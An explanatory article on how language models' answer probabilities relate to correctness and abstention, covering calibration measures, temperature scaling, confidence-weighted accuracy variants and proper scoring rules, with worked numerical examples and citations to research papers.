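# Confidence-weighted accuracy and whether language models' internal confidence drives decisions to abstain

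## What it means for a language model to be confident and to abstain

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a digit) that could come next. When the text is a multiple-choice question, some of that probability falls on the labels of the answer options. The probability of the label the model picks resembles confidence in the everyday sense, an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Researchers check how often answers with high probability are correct. Some also score models by confidence-weighted accuracy, which gives a correct answer more credit at probability 0.9 than at 0.4. It is harder to determine whether the model itself relies on this or a similar estimate when it declines to answer, which researchers call abstention.

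### From raw scores to a probability

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked several models multiple-choice questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The options are 1) Linus Pauling, 2) Michael Sugeno, 3) Kazuo Tanaka and 4) Golden Gate, and the correct answer is option 2. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be 1, 2, 3 or 4.

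The network's final step gives every token a raw score, or logit, which can be any number. Suppose (these scores are made up) that the digits 1 to 4 get logits of 1, 4, 3 and −1. A function called softmax turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The four exponentials are 2.7, 54.6, 20.1 and 0.4, which add up to 77.8, so option 2 has a probability of 54.6/77.8, or 0.70. This is the model's top-option probability. Under greedy decoding, the model always prints its most probable token, so it answers "2". With random sampling, it would print "3" about one time in four.

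That 0.70 depends on which options are listed. If Sugeno were removed and the other three logits stayed the same, Tanaka's probability would rise from 0.26 to 0.87, although Tanaka would still be wrong. The probability can also depend on how an answer is worded. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) uses the probability of the whole answer text, divided by the total for all the candidates. In one of its examples, the right answer, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94. Reading the probabilities of single digits avoids this problem, but accuracy and confidence then shift with the position of each answer in the list, as Kumaran and colleagues note.

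### Three things that go by the name of confidence

Top-option probability is the measure that researchers can read directly from the output, without asking the model to do anything beyond answering. However, they need access to the probabilities, which the providers of many deployed models don't offer. The measure is also less suited to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Their uncertainty is spread over that text, so the probability of the last digit reflects only a small part of it, according to Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

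Verbal confidence is what a model states when asked how sure it is. Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a new prompt with the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and had it choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Other experimenters ask for a number from 0 to 100. In both cases the reply is generated text, and it need not match the top-option probability. It may also hardly vary between questions. Kumaran found that Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, put its confidence at 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one benchmark.

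Confidence can also mean a state inside the network, a pattern of activity that varies with how likely the model is to stand by its answer. Both the output probability and the verbal report might partly reflect such a state. This is a hypothesis about how the network works, and researchers have to estimate the state's value from the network's internal numbers.

### Calibration, AUROC and coverage

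A confidence measure is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies: of a hundred answers with a confidence of 0.70, about seventy should be right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size:

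$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.50, and 18 are right, an accuracy of 0.45. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

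In this example the model is overconfident in both bins, and real models often err in that direction. Jiang and colleagues give the case of T5, an early Google model, which had to name the process whose products are oxygen and sugar. It put a probability of 1.00, after rounding, on respiration. The standard cheap remedy is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, judged the simplest and fastest of the methods they tried and often the most effective. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature $\tau$, before the softmax. A $\tau$ above 1 flattens the distribution; a $\tau$ below 1 sharpens it. For the award question it works out like this:

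| Option | Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1) Linus Pauling | 1 | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.188 |
| 2) Michael Sugeno | 4 | 0.702 | 0.523 | 0.391 |
| 3) Kazuo Tanaka | 3 | 0.258 | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| 4) Golden Gate | −1 | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.115 |

Researchers choose the temperature $\tau$ on a separate set of questions. Kumaran and colleagues picked the value with the lowest ECE, whereas Jiang and colleagues picked the one that made the correct answers most probable. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues arrived at 4.1, which gives an idea of how overconfident its raw probabilities were. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out, accuracy does not change, because the most probable option is the same at any temperature. The probability of that option after this correction is the model's calibrated confidence.

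A confidence measure can be well calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the example of 100 answers, 63 were right, so a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.63 would have an ECE of zero even though its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.4, the right answer has the higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.67. Researchers can also compute AUROC with abstention in place of correctness, then compare the two values to see which a signal predicts better.

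Kumaran and colleagues state that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps confidence values in the same order. This is always true with two options, but with four the order can change because the top option's probability also depends on how the losing options' logits differ from one another. For example, a question with logits of 3.2, 0, 0 and 0 has a top-option probability of 0.89, and one with logits of 2, 0, −8 and −8 has a top-option probability of 0.88. At a temperature of 4, these become 0.43 and 0.56, which reverses their order. How often this happens with real questions would have to be measured, but it means that calibrated confidence and raw top-option probability are not quite interchangeable as predictors.

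Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining. If the model in the ECE example answered only the sixty questions in its high-confidence bin, its coverage would be 60%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise from 63% to 75%. A model can easily raise either figure by letting the other fall, so the accuracy of a model that may abstain means little without its coverage. A model's threshold is the confidence level below which it abstains more often than it answers.

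### Declining because of doubt, and declining for other reasons

Abstention here means declining to answer because the answer is uncertain. Chatbots also refuse requests that their developers consider harmful. These refusals can look identical to abstentions ("I can't answer that"), but low confidence doesn't cause them. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may have a correct recipe among its most probable continuations. Trivia questions such as the one about the Rosenblatt Award keep safety refusals out of the data, because nobody has a reason to withhold the name of a prizewinner.

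Most of the dispute over these experiments depends on the distinction between confidence that an outsider can measure and confidence that the model itself uses. A high AUROC establishes that top-option probability carries information about correctness. An engineer can use that information by discarding every answer with a probability below 0.7, even if the model makes no use of it. Even a model that abstains by itself, and mostly on its low-confidence questions, might be reacting to something else that accompanies low confidence, such as an obscure topic or a long question.

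### The animal experiments behind the design

Psychologists have debated this problem for decades in animals, which can't be asked how sure they are. Their usual tool is the opt-out test. Crystal's *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019) describes the best-known version, which Rob Hampton ran on rhesus monkeys in 2001. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test or decline it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining always earned a less attractive food. On some trials the monkey had to take the test. If monkeys can tell when they have forgotten, they should decline more often after long delays and do better on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. Hampton found both patterns.

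In *Metacognition in the Rat*, Foote and Crystal (2007) adapted the design to rats, which had to classify a noise of two to eight seconds as short or long. The right lever earned six pellets, the wrong lever none, and declining three. The rats declined more often when the noise was close to the boundary, and their accuracy on hard noises fell further when they could not decline. (A blind guess between the two levers also earns three pellets on average, so declining made the reward certain but never raised the expected number of pellets.) In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) replaced declining with waiting. Rats sorted odours into two categories and then waited for a delayed reward, and they were more willing to wait when a model of the decision predicted higher confidence. Kumaran uses the same order of events,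 in which the language model first answers and then either submits the answer to a fictitious user or withdraws it with "I don't know". The rat's waiting is itself the measure of confidence, whereas a researcher can measure a language model's confidence before it makes this choice and then test whether that confidence predicts the choice.

The animal results are weaker evidence than they first seemed. In 2008 J. David Smith and colleagues built a simple simulation that gives each response a strength and picks the strongest. The strengths of the two ordinary responses fall as the stimulus gets harder, while the strength of "decline" stays constant. The simulation reproduces both of Hampton's patterns without any self-assessment. Crystal, who had co-written the rat study, came to think that such models weaken the case for metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes. Subias,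 Katsu and Yamada (2024) are more optimistic. In *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, they report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognition, though they concede that no single test design rules out other explanations.

Smith's simulation applies almost unchanged to language models. If the award question has a fifth option, "abstain", with a fixed logit of 3.5, the model still answers "Sugeno", which has a logit of 4. On a question where the best option's logit is only 3, the model abstains. Such a model would typically abstain more often when its confidence is lower, as would a model with a confidence-driven policy. This counts as using confidence in a modest sense, because the strength of the leading answer determines whether the model abstains. A stricter definition would require the model to assess its own answer separately, which it doesn't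 do here.

### Looking inside, and interfering

When a language model's internals are open, experimenters can study them as well as the model's behaviour. These models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The final state of this vector at the last token before the answer determines the logits.

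A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector, with weights that a researcher fits so that the sum predicts some quantity, such as whether the answer is correct. If the probe also works on questions outside its training set, the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form, but later layers may not use it. The choice of token also matters. Kumaran and colleagues look at the last token before the answer, while Kumaran looks just after it, and research on people gives some reason to expect a difference. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, point out that people sometimes change their minds between choosing and rating their confidence, so at least some of the relevant processing must come after the choice.

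Activation steering changes the vector instead of reading it. In the common recipe the experimenter averages the residual stream over a group of high-confidence questions, subtracts the average for a low-confidence group, and adds the difference $\mathbf{v}$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, while the model works on new questions:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

If a positive $\alpha$ makes the model abstain less and a negative $\alpha$ makes it abstain more, then something in the direction $\mathbf{v}$ affects the decision. Because $\mathbf{v}$ includes every average difference between the two groups, including any difference in the inclination to abstain, whether that something is confidence depends on how well the experimenter matched the groups.

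Benchmark scores, calibration and probes help show whether a model's confidence can be read. Records of when models abstain can show that a signal may be what the model uses, and can rule out alternatives such as question difficulty. Experiments that change the instructions, for instance by telling the model to abstain below 80% confidence, give more direct evidence about the decision rule, provided that the model abstains first on the questions where its confidence is lowest. Without that check, a model that simply abstained more when given a higher threshold would also seem to comply. Steering, which shifts the model's activations along a chosen direction, is the most direct test of whether the model uses confidence, but it also depends most on the experimenter having labelled that direction correctly.

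## Scoring answers by the probability of the chosen option

Ordinary accuracy gives a model the same credit for "Michael Sugeno" whether it put a probability of 0.70 or 0.30 on that option. Several researchers have proposed scores that reflect the difference. Some share the name confidence-weighted accuracy but use different formulas, which can give very different numbers for the same answers.

### Three scores that are easy to confuse

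Suppose a model answers five questions with four options each (the numbers are made up):

| Question | Top-option probability | Right? | Probability of the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | yes | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | no | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | no | 0.3 |

Three of the five answers are right, so accuracy is 0.60. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, define confidence-weighted accuracy as the share of the model's total confidence that falls on right answers. If $c_i$ is the top-option probability on question $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this normalised score is

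$$\frac{\sum_i c_i r_i}{\sum_i c_i} = \frac{0.9+0.8+0.5}{3.2} = 0.6875$$

This ratio is the probability of picking a correct answer if one of the five is drawn at random, with each answer's chance proportional to its confidence. *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025) uses the same ratio, under the name "weighted Pass@1", for several attempts at one task instead of answers to several questions.

The plain mean has the same numerator and divides it by the number of questions, so a wrong answer counts as zero:

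$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i r_i = \frac{2.2}{5} = 0.44$$

This score doesn't seem to have a settled name. The most similar published score is from Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certainly Uncertain*. They also call their score confidence-weighted accuracy, but they subtract the confidence of each wrong answer. With the five confidences above, that gives (2.2 − 1.0)/5 = 0.24. They also measure confidence differently, by asking the model whether its answer is correct and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Their test consists of questions about images, and "I don't know" is the right answer to about half of them.

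The mean probability of the correct option also gives some credit on questions that the model got wrong. In the example it is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3)/5 = 0.56. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) calls it softmax-based accuracy. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) derives a similar quantity, the mean probability of a correct answer, by running the model repeatedly on each question. The mean probability of the correct option is the expected accuracy of a model that samples its answers instead of always printing the most probable one, and it can be far from ordinary accuracy. In an example from *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, a model chooses between two options and gives the correct one a probability just above 0.5 on 80% of items and close to 0 on the rest. It is right 80% of the time if it prints the top option and about 40% of the time if it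 samples.

The plain mean equals the normalised score times the average confidence, here 0.6875 × 0.64 = 0.44. A model can therefore raise its plain mean either by concentrating its confidence on the questions it answers correctly or by being more confident on all questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids combining these effects by reporting accuracy and average confidence in the chosen option separately, which would be 0.60 and 0.64 here.

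Martin-Maroto and colleagues also show what separates the normalised score from accuracy. With bars for averages over the questions,

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i r_i}{\sum_i c_i} = \bar r + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c, r)}{\bar c}$$

The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, 0.44 − 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.056. Dividing by the average confidence of 0.64 gives 0.0875, and adding the accuracy of 0.60 gives 0.6875 again. So the normalised score is above accuracy only if the model is more confident, on average, on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong. If its confidence is the same on every question, the score equals its accuracy.

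The same thing nearly happens on easy benchmarks. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) averaged three small models' top-option probabilities for each of a thousand questions per benchmark. On ARC (school science) and CommonsenseQA, the average was close to 1.0 for most questions. Because the weights are so similar, confidence-weighting can hardly change the result.

### What the scores reward

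If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the question's expected contribution to the plain mean is 0.6 times the model's confidence. A confidence of 0.6, which matches the chance of being right, contributes 0.36 on average, and a confidence of 1 contributes 0.60. The plain mean therefore favours overconfidence at any chance of being right, because it doesn't penalise confidence in wrong answers.

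Subtracting the confidence of wrong answers, as Chandu and colleagues do, only partly solves the problem. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, its expected contribution is 0.6*c* − 0.4*c*, or 0.2*c*, which is still highest at a confidence of 1. If the chance is below 50%, the best confidence is zero. They support their score by showing that, across versions of their models, it rises with accuracy and falls with expected calibration error (ECE), but a formula that rewards exaggeration could also show this correlation.

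*Trust, or Don't Predict* (2025) proposes a related score, confidence-weighted selective accuracy. It ignores answers below an abstention threshold $\tau$ and gives the others a weight of $(c-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, which is added for right answers and subtracted for wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the first three answers in the example contribute 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, and the fourth is ignored. Overconfident errors get the largest penalty, as intended, but the weight is again linear in $c$, so a model with a 60% chance of being right still gets its highest expected score by reporting a confidence of 1.

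A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, give the defining property: if the true probabilities are $\mathbf p$, no other forecast $\mathbf q$ has a lower expected cost than $\mathbf p$ itself. The best-known example is the Brier score. In the version that *WorldReasoner* (2026) uses for multiple-choice forecasts, a right answer costs $(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one costs $c^2$. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected cost is

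$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

Its slope is $2(c-p)$, so the cost falls until $c$ reaches $p$ and rises afterwards. For a 60% chance, the scores compare as follows:

| Score | Confidence 0.6 | Confidence 1 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.60 | overclaiming |
| Chandu and colleagues (higher is better) | 0.12 | 0.20 | overclaiming |
| Selective accuracy, threshold 0.5 (higher is better) | 0.04 | 0.20 | overclaiming |
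| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.40 | honesty |

The normalised score isn't in the table because the effect of one answer depends on all the others. Suppose the other answers have a total confidence of $S$, of which $R$ falls on right answers. Adding an answer with confidence $c$ and a chance $p$ of being right makes the expected score $(R+pc)/(S+c)$. This rises with $c$ if $p$ is greater than $R/S$, the score on the other answers, and falls if $p$ is smaller. The five answers above score 0.6875, so a model adding a sixth would maximise its expected score by reporting full confidence if its chance of being right is 75%, and as little confidence as possible if its chance is 60%. The normalised score therefore rewards both overstating and understating confidence.

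In an ordinary benchmark run, the model's probabilities follow from its logits and aren't adjusted to raise the score. The incentive matters when people choose between models, prompts or temperatures by their scores, or train a model on the score directly. Fu (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, reports that when models reason before choosing an option, their confidence in it goes up, especially when they are wrong. This could mislead people who rely on the score, because the plain mean would count the increase on right answers as an improvement, even with no change in accuracy, and would leave out the larger increase on wrong ones. Fu advises caution in using these probabilities for evaluation when the prompt asks for reasoning.

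### Why the normalised score needs a companion

Multiplying every confidence by the same number leaves the normalised score unchanged, because the number cancels. As a result, the score can't detect that a model is too confident overall. Consider two models that each get 60 of 100 questions right, one with a confidence of 0.60 on every answer and the other with 0.99:

| | Confidence 0.60 | Confidence 0.99 |
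|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Normalised score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Plain mean | 0.36 | 0.594 |
| Calibrated Size Ratio | 1 | 40 |

The measure in the last row is the one that Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose to report alongside the normalised score. It adds up $1/(1-c_i)$ over the wrong answers and divides by the number of all answers:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,r_i=0} \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

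A calibrated model is wrong on a fraction $1-c$ of the answers to which it gives confidence $c$. Each of those errors has weight $1/(1-c)$, so the two factors cancel and the ratio is 1, apart from chance variation. For the second model, each of the 40 errors has weight 100, so the ratio is 4,000/100 = 40. The name comes from the fact that a calibrated model would need a test about 40 times as long to produce errors like these.

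ECE would also show that the second model is miscalibrated, with a value of 0.39. Martin-Maroto and colleagues object that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every level of confidence. If accuracy is 0.05 below confidence, the error rate at a confidence of 0.55 is 50% instead of 45%, but at 0.95 it is 10% instead of 5%, twice as many errors as the user expected. They also prove that a single error at a confidence close enough to 1 can make the Calibrated Size Ratio arbitrarily large while ECE stays below $1/N$.

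They argue for using both measures because neither covers what the other does. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has a ratio of 1 and an ECE of zero, but its normalised score stays at the level of its accuracy, which shows that the confidence is uninformative. When confidence is informative, the score should rise above accuracy. For a calibrated model whose confidences $c$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected score is the average of $c^2$ divided by the average of $c$, or (1/3)/(1/2) = 0.667. Martin-Maroto and colleagues simulated this case and got 0.6655, with an accuracy of 0.50.

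They also tried the pair on fifteen real datasets with XGBoost, which classifies by combining many decision trees. They compared its raw confidences with those adjusted by each of two standard corrections. Accuracy averaged 0.855 in all three cases.

| Confidences | Normalised score | Calibrated Size Ratio | Datasets more than one standard deviation above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.876 | 1.12 | 6 of 15 |
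| Isotonic regression | 0.884 | 326,167 | 11 of 15 |
| Platt scaling | 0.879 | 0.90 | 3 of 15 |

Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, had the best normalised score, so anyone choosing by that score alone would have picked it. But its ratio was very poor, because its top step often assigns a confidence of exactly 1 and some of those answers are wrong. A better score doesn't always come with more risk. In the paper's averages, Platt scaling does better than the raw confidences on both, although the paper's text describes score and risk as rising together across the three versions.

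The Calibrated Size Ratio can equal 1 even when a model is miscalibrated, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are wrong 20% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.5 and are never wrong. The first half contributes 1 to the ratio and the second contributes 0, so the ratio is 1.

It is also unstable near certainty. To judge whether a ratio above 1 could be bad luck, Martin-Maroto and colleagues divide the excess by a standard deviation

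$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{1-c_i}}$$

and look up the result in the normal distribution. In simulations with a calibrated model and 100 answers, 0.70% of runs were more than three standard deviations too high, against the 0.13% that a normal distribution predicts. They call the number they look up a risk probability, but it is one minus an ordinary p-value. It measures how surprising the errors would be if the model were calibrated, which is different from the probability that the model is overconfident. Both formulas break down at a confidence of exactly 1, and language models often come close to that on easy questions. They suggest capping the confidences slightly below 1 and leave a full analysis for later work. They did not test language models, so how the ratio behaves with such confidences is still an open question.

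### Which probability goes into the formula

All these formulas take the top-option probability as given, but researchers extract it in different ways. The most consequential choice is whether to count only the options. A model may put much of its probability on tokens that aren't answers, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. The raw version uses the probability of the chosen label $\ell^*$ as it stands, while the label-normalised version divides it by the total for all valid labels:

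$$P(\ell^*) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{P(\ell^*)}{\sum_{\ell} P(\ell)}$$

If the digits 1 to 4 together had only half of the total probability on the award question, Sugeno's 0.70 would be the label-normalised probability, and the raw probability would be 0.35.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared ECE computed from raw and label-normalised probabilities for five small open models on five benchmarks, with five prompts each. The two values differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the 125 combinations. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B-Instruct on SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews, where ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities, indicating poor calibration, and 0.066 with label-normalised ones, indicating good calibration. Differences were largest with prompts that included worked examples or asked for reasoning, where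 the probability often spreads to other tokens. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend that researchers state which version they use, and prefer the normalised one for comparisons between papers.

The choice between raw and label-normalised probabilities also affects confidence-weighted accuracy. Suppose a model gives one right and one wrong answer, both with a label-normalised probability of 0.8. The labels hold all of the probability for the right answer but only half for the wrong one. With label-normalised probabilities, the normalised score is 0.50. With raw probabilities, the weights are 0.8 and 0.4, and the score is 0.67. In this case the raw probabilities contain extra information about which answer is wrong, but a small total for the labels may only mean that the model was about to write a sentence first. Increasing the total probability on the answer choices also does not always improve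 accuracy (*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, 2023).

Smaller choices in the scoring method also affect the results. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) normalises the probabilities over the valid options and calls the largest one "top-label confidence"; others call it maximum softmax probability. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that could stand for a letter, because a tokenizer may encode "A" with and without a space before it as different tokens. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) scores the text of each option instead of its label and derives two confidences, one from the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities and one from their average. The two can favour different answers. If a one-token option has a log-probability of −1.5 and a three-token option has a total of −3,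 the sums favour the short option with a confidence of 0.82, while the averages (−1.5 and −1) favour the long one with 0.62. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared scoring by text with scoring by label and found that the choice of method changes the predictions.

The scores also depend on temperature. Very low temperatures push the top option's probability towards 1 on every question, so all three scores approach ordinary accuracy. At very high temperatures, every option's probability on a four-option question approaches 0.25. The normalised score then approaches accuracy again, the plain mean approaches a quarter of accuracy, and the mean probability of the correct option approaches 0.25 regardless of the model's accuracy. A plain mean calculated from raw probabilities therefore isn't comparable with one calculated from calibrated confidence,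 even for the same model on the same questions.

In between, temperature scaling can reorder questions, as noted earlier, and this affects the scores too. Take these two questions:

| Logits | Top-option probability at τ = 1 | At τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −3, −3 | 0.728 | 0.449 |
| 2.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.751 | 0.366 |

At low temperatures, the top option's probability depends mostly on the gap between the two highest logits, which is smaller for the question with logits of 3, 2, −3 and −3. At high temperatures, it depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all four. That distance is 3.25 for this question and 1.65 for the other. If the model gets this question right and the other wrong, the normalised score rises from 0.49 at a temperature of 1 to 0.55 at a temperature of 4. The AUROC rises from 0 to 1 because there are only two answers to compare. Martin-Maroto and colleagues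 note that renormalising across the options within each question can change an AUROC. Temperature scaling involves this kind of renormalisation.

### Decision theory, distributions and school tests

The Brier score for the chosen answer encourages a model to state its confidence honestly, but doesn't reward it for being right. A model can get a perfect score by choosing a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Top-option probability can't be zero, since with four options it is at least 0.25. *Methods of self-assessment of confidence for secondary school maths students* (2023) describes a milder version of this problem in a test that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a further score for confidence. A student who thinks the chance of being right is below 0.2 gains slightly by switching to an answer that is certainly wrong and declaring it wrong.

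Estienne and colleagues start from what a user does with an answer and its confidence. The user either accepts the answer, at a cost of 1 if it is wrong, or rejects it at a fixed cost $\gamma$. The best policy is to reject whenever $1-c$ is greater than $\gamma$. Because $\gamma$ differs between users, they average the resulting cost over its possible values, with a parameter $n$ that determines how much weight the cheap rejections get. With $n=1$ and four options, their formula works out at

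$$\frac{(1-c)^2}{0.5625}\ \text{ for a right answer}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{c^2+0.5}{0.5625}\ \text{ for a wrong one}$$

This is the Brier score plus half the error rate, divided by a constant. It is still a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% gives an expected loss of 0.78, while reporting 100% gives 1.07. When accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, they recommend $n=0$, which penalises confident errors much more heavily. As $n$ grows, the measure approaches the ordinary error rate. They intend it to replace the area under the risk–coverage curve, a popular measure that depends only on the order of the confidences and so doesn't penalise inflated ones.

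Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects to something else. Two models may both put 40% on the correct option, but one puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". The mean probability of the correct option treats them alike. The Distributional Correctness Score uses the probability of the correct answer $p_c$, of all wrong answers $P_W$, and of "I don't know":

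$$(l_c\,p_c - l_w\,P_W)\,(1-p_{\text{idk}})$$

With both weights $l_c$ and $l_w$ at 1, the two models score −0.19 and +0.12. Burns adapted twelve benchmarks to this scoring rule and tested six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The strongest model's best score was 0.19, on a benchmark where its accuracy was 0.678.

The weights also set the probability of being right above which guessing beats abstaining. This threshold is $l_w/(l_c+l_w)$, which is 0.5 by default. Burns suggests $l_w=3$ for a threshold of 0.75, although the definition in the same paper requires $l_c$ to be at least as large as $l_w$. Above the threshold, the score has the same defect as the plain mean, because it rewards a model for overstating its confidence. A model that is 60% sure of one of two options has an expected score of 0.04 if it reports 60% and 40%, but 0.20 if it puts all the probability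 on the likelier one. Burns says the aim is trustworthy behaviour and not calibrated probabilities, but it isn't obvious that a score five times as high for false certainty would encourage trustworthy behaviour.

Teachers had worked on the same problem long before. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) traces the idea of marking students on the probabilities they give to Bruno de Finetti in 1965, and takes a simpler scheme from Gardner-Medwin (2006). In that scheme, called confidence-based marking, the student picks one of three levels of confidence along with the answer:

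| Level | If right | If wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Medium | +2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | +3 | −6 | above 80% |

The last column follows from the marks. At a 60% chance of being correct, the three levels earn 0.6, 0.4 and −0.6 on average, so overstating confidence lowers a student's expected mark. However, students can report only three levels of confidence. When a question has only a few options, an obvious alternative, according to the maths study, is to ask for a probability for every option and score those probabilities directly.

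*Check The Scoreboard* tried both kinds of marking, among other schemes, on 31 language models and samples of a thousand questions from three benchmarks. Confidence-based marking ranked the models much as accuracy did. Asking for a probability for every option and applying the Brier score changed the ranking more than rewording the standard prompt did. Weaker models were more likely to contradict themselves, for instance by giving their highest probability to an option they had not chosen under the standard prompt. Both schemes used the confidence that models stated in their replies, so the rankings could differ if top-option probabilities were used instead.

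## Benchmark evidence that multiple-choice confidence tracks correctness

Weighting answers by top-option probability makes sense only if that probability tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers have tested this on many benchmarks since 2022 and have usually found that it is. The size of the gap depends on the model, the questions and the prompt, and a model can show a gap while being badly calibrated.

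### The lettered prompt

The claim goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic language models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). The models had been pretrained to continue text but not trained further as chat assistants.

The prompt contained the question, then the lettered options, then the word "Answer:". In one example, the question was who the first US president was, and the options were (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial to show the model the options before it chooses. Without the list, different wordings of the right answer split the probability, as "devoted" and "dedicated" did in the first section. They also expected single-token labels to help.

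With this format, the largest model was well calibrated on benchmarks as different as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and LogiQA (logic problems, which the models found hard). Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included five worked examples. On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, calibration error had no noticeable relation to accuracy, so a model could be well calibrated on a task it did badly at.

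The probabilities a model assigns to multiple-choice answers only compare the listed options with one another. A model that judged each option separately would also detect when all of them were wrong. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by replacing the last option with "none of the above", which made the new option correct whenever the old one had been. Accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply and calibration got worse. Even the largest model still chose "none of the above" too rarely when given twenty worked examples.

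In another experiment, they showed the model a question with a single proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on this too, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Since it could judge an answer without seeing the alternatives, at least part of the trouble with "none of the above" seems to come from the phrase itself.

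### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

Most people use chat models, which developers train further on human judgements of their replies. Kadavath and colleagues tested one and found it far too confident. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three benchmarks. The overconfidence didn't surprise them, because this kind of training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. But they warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways a single temperature can't undo.

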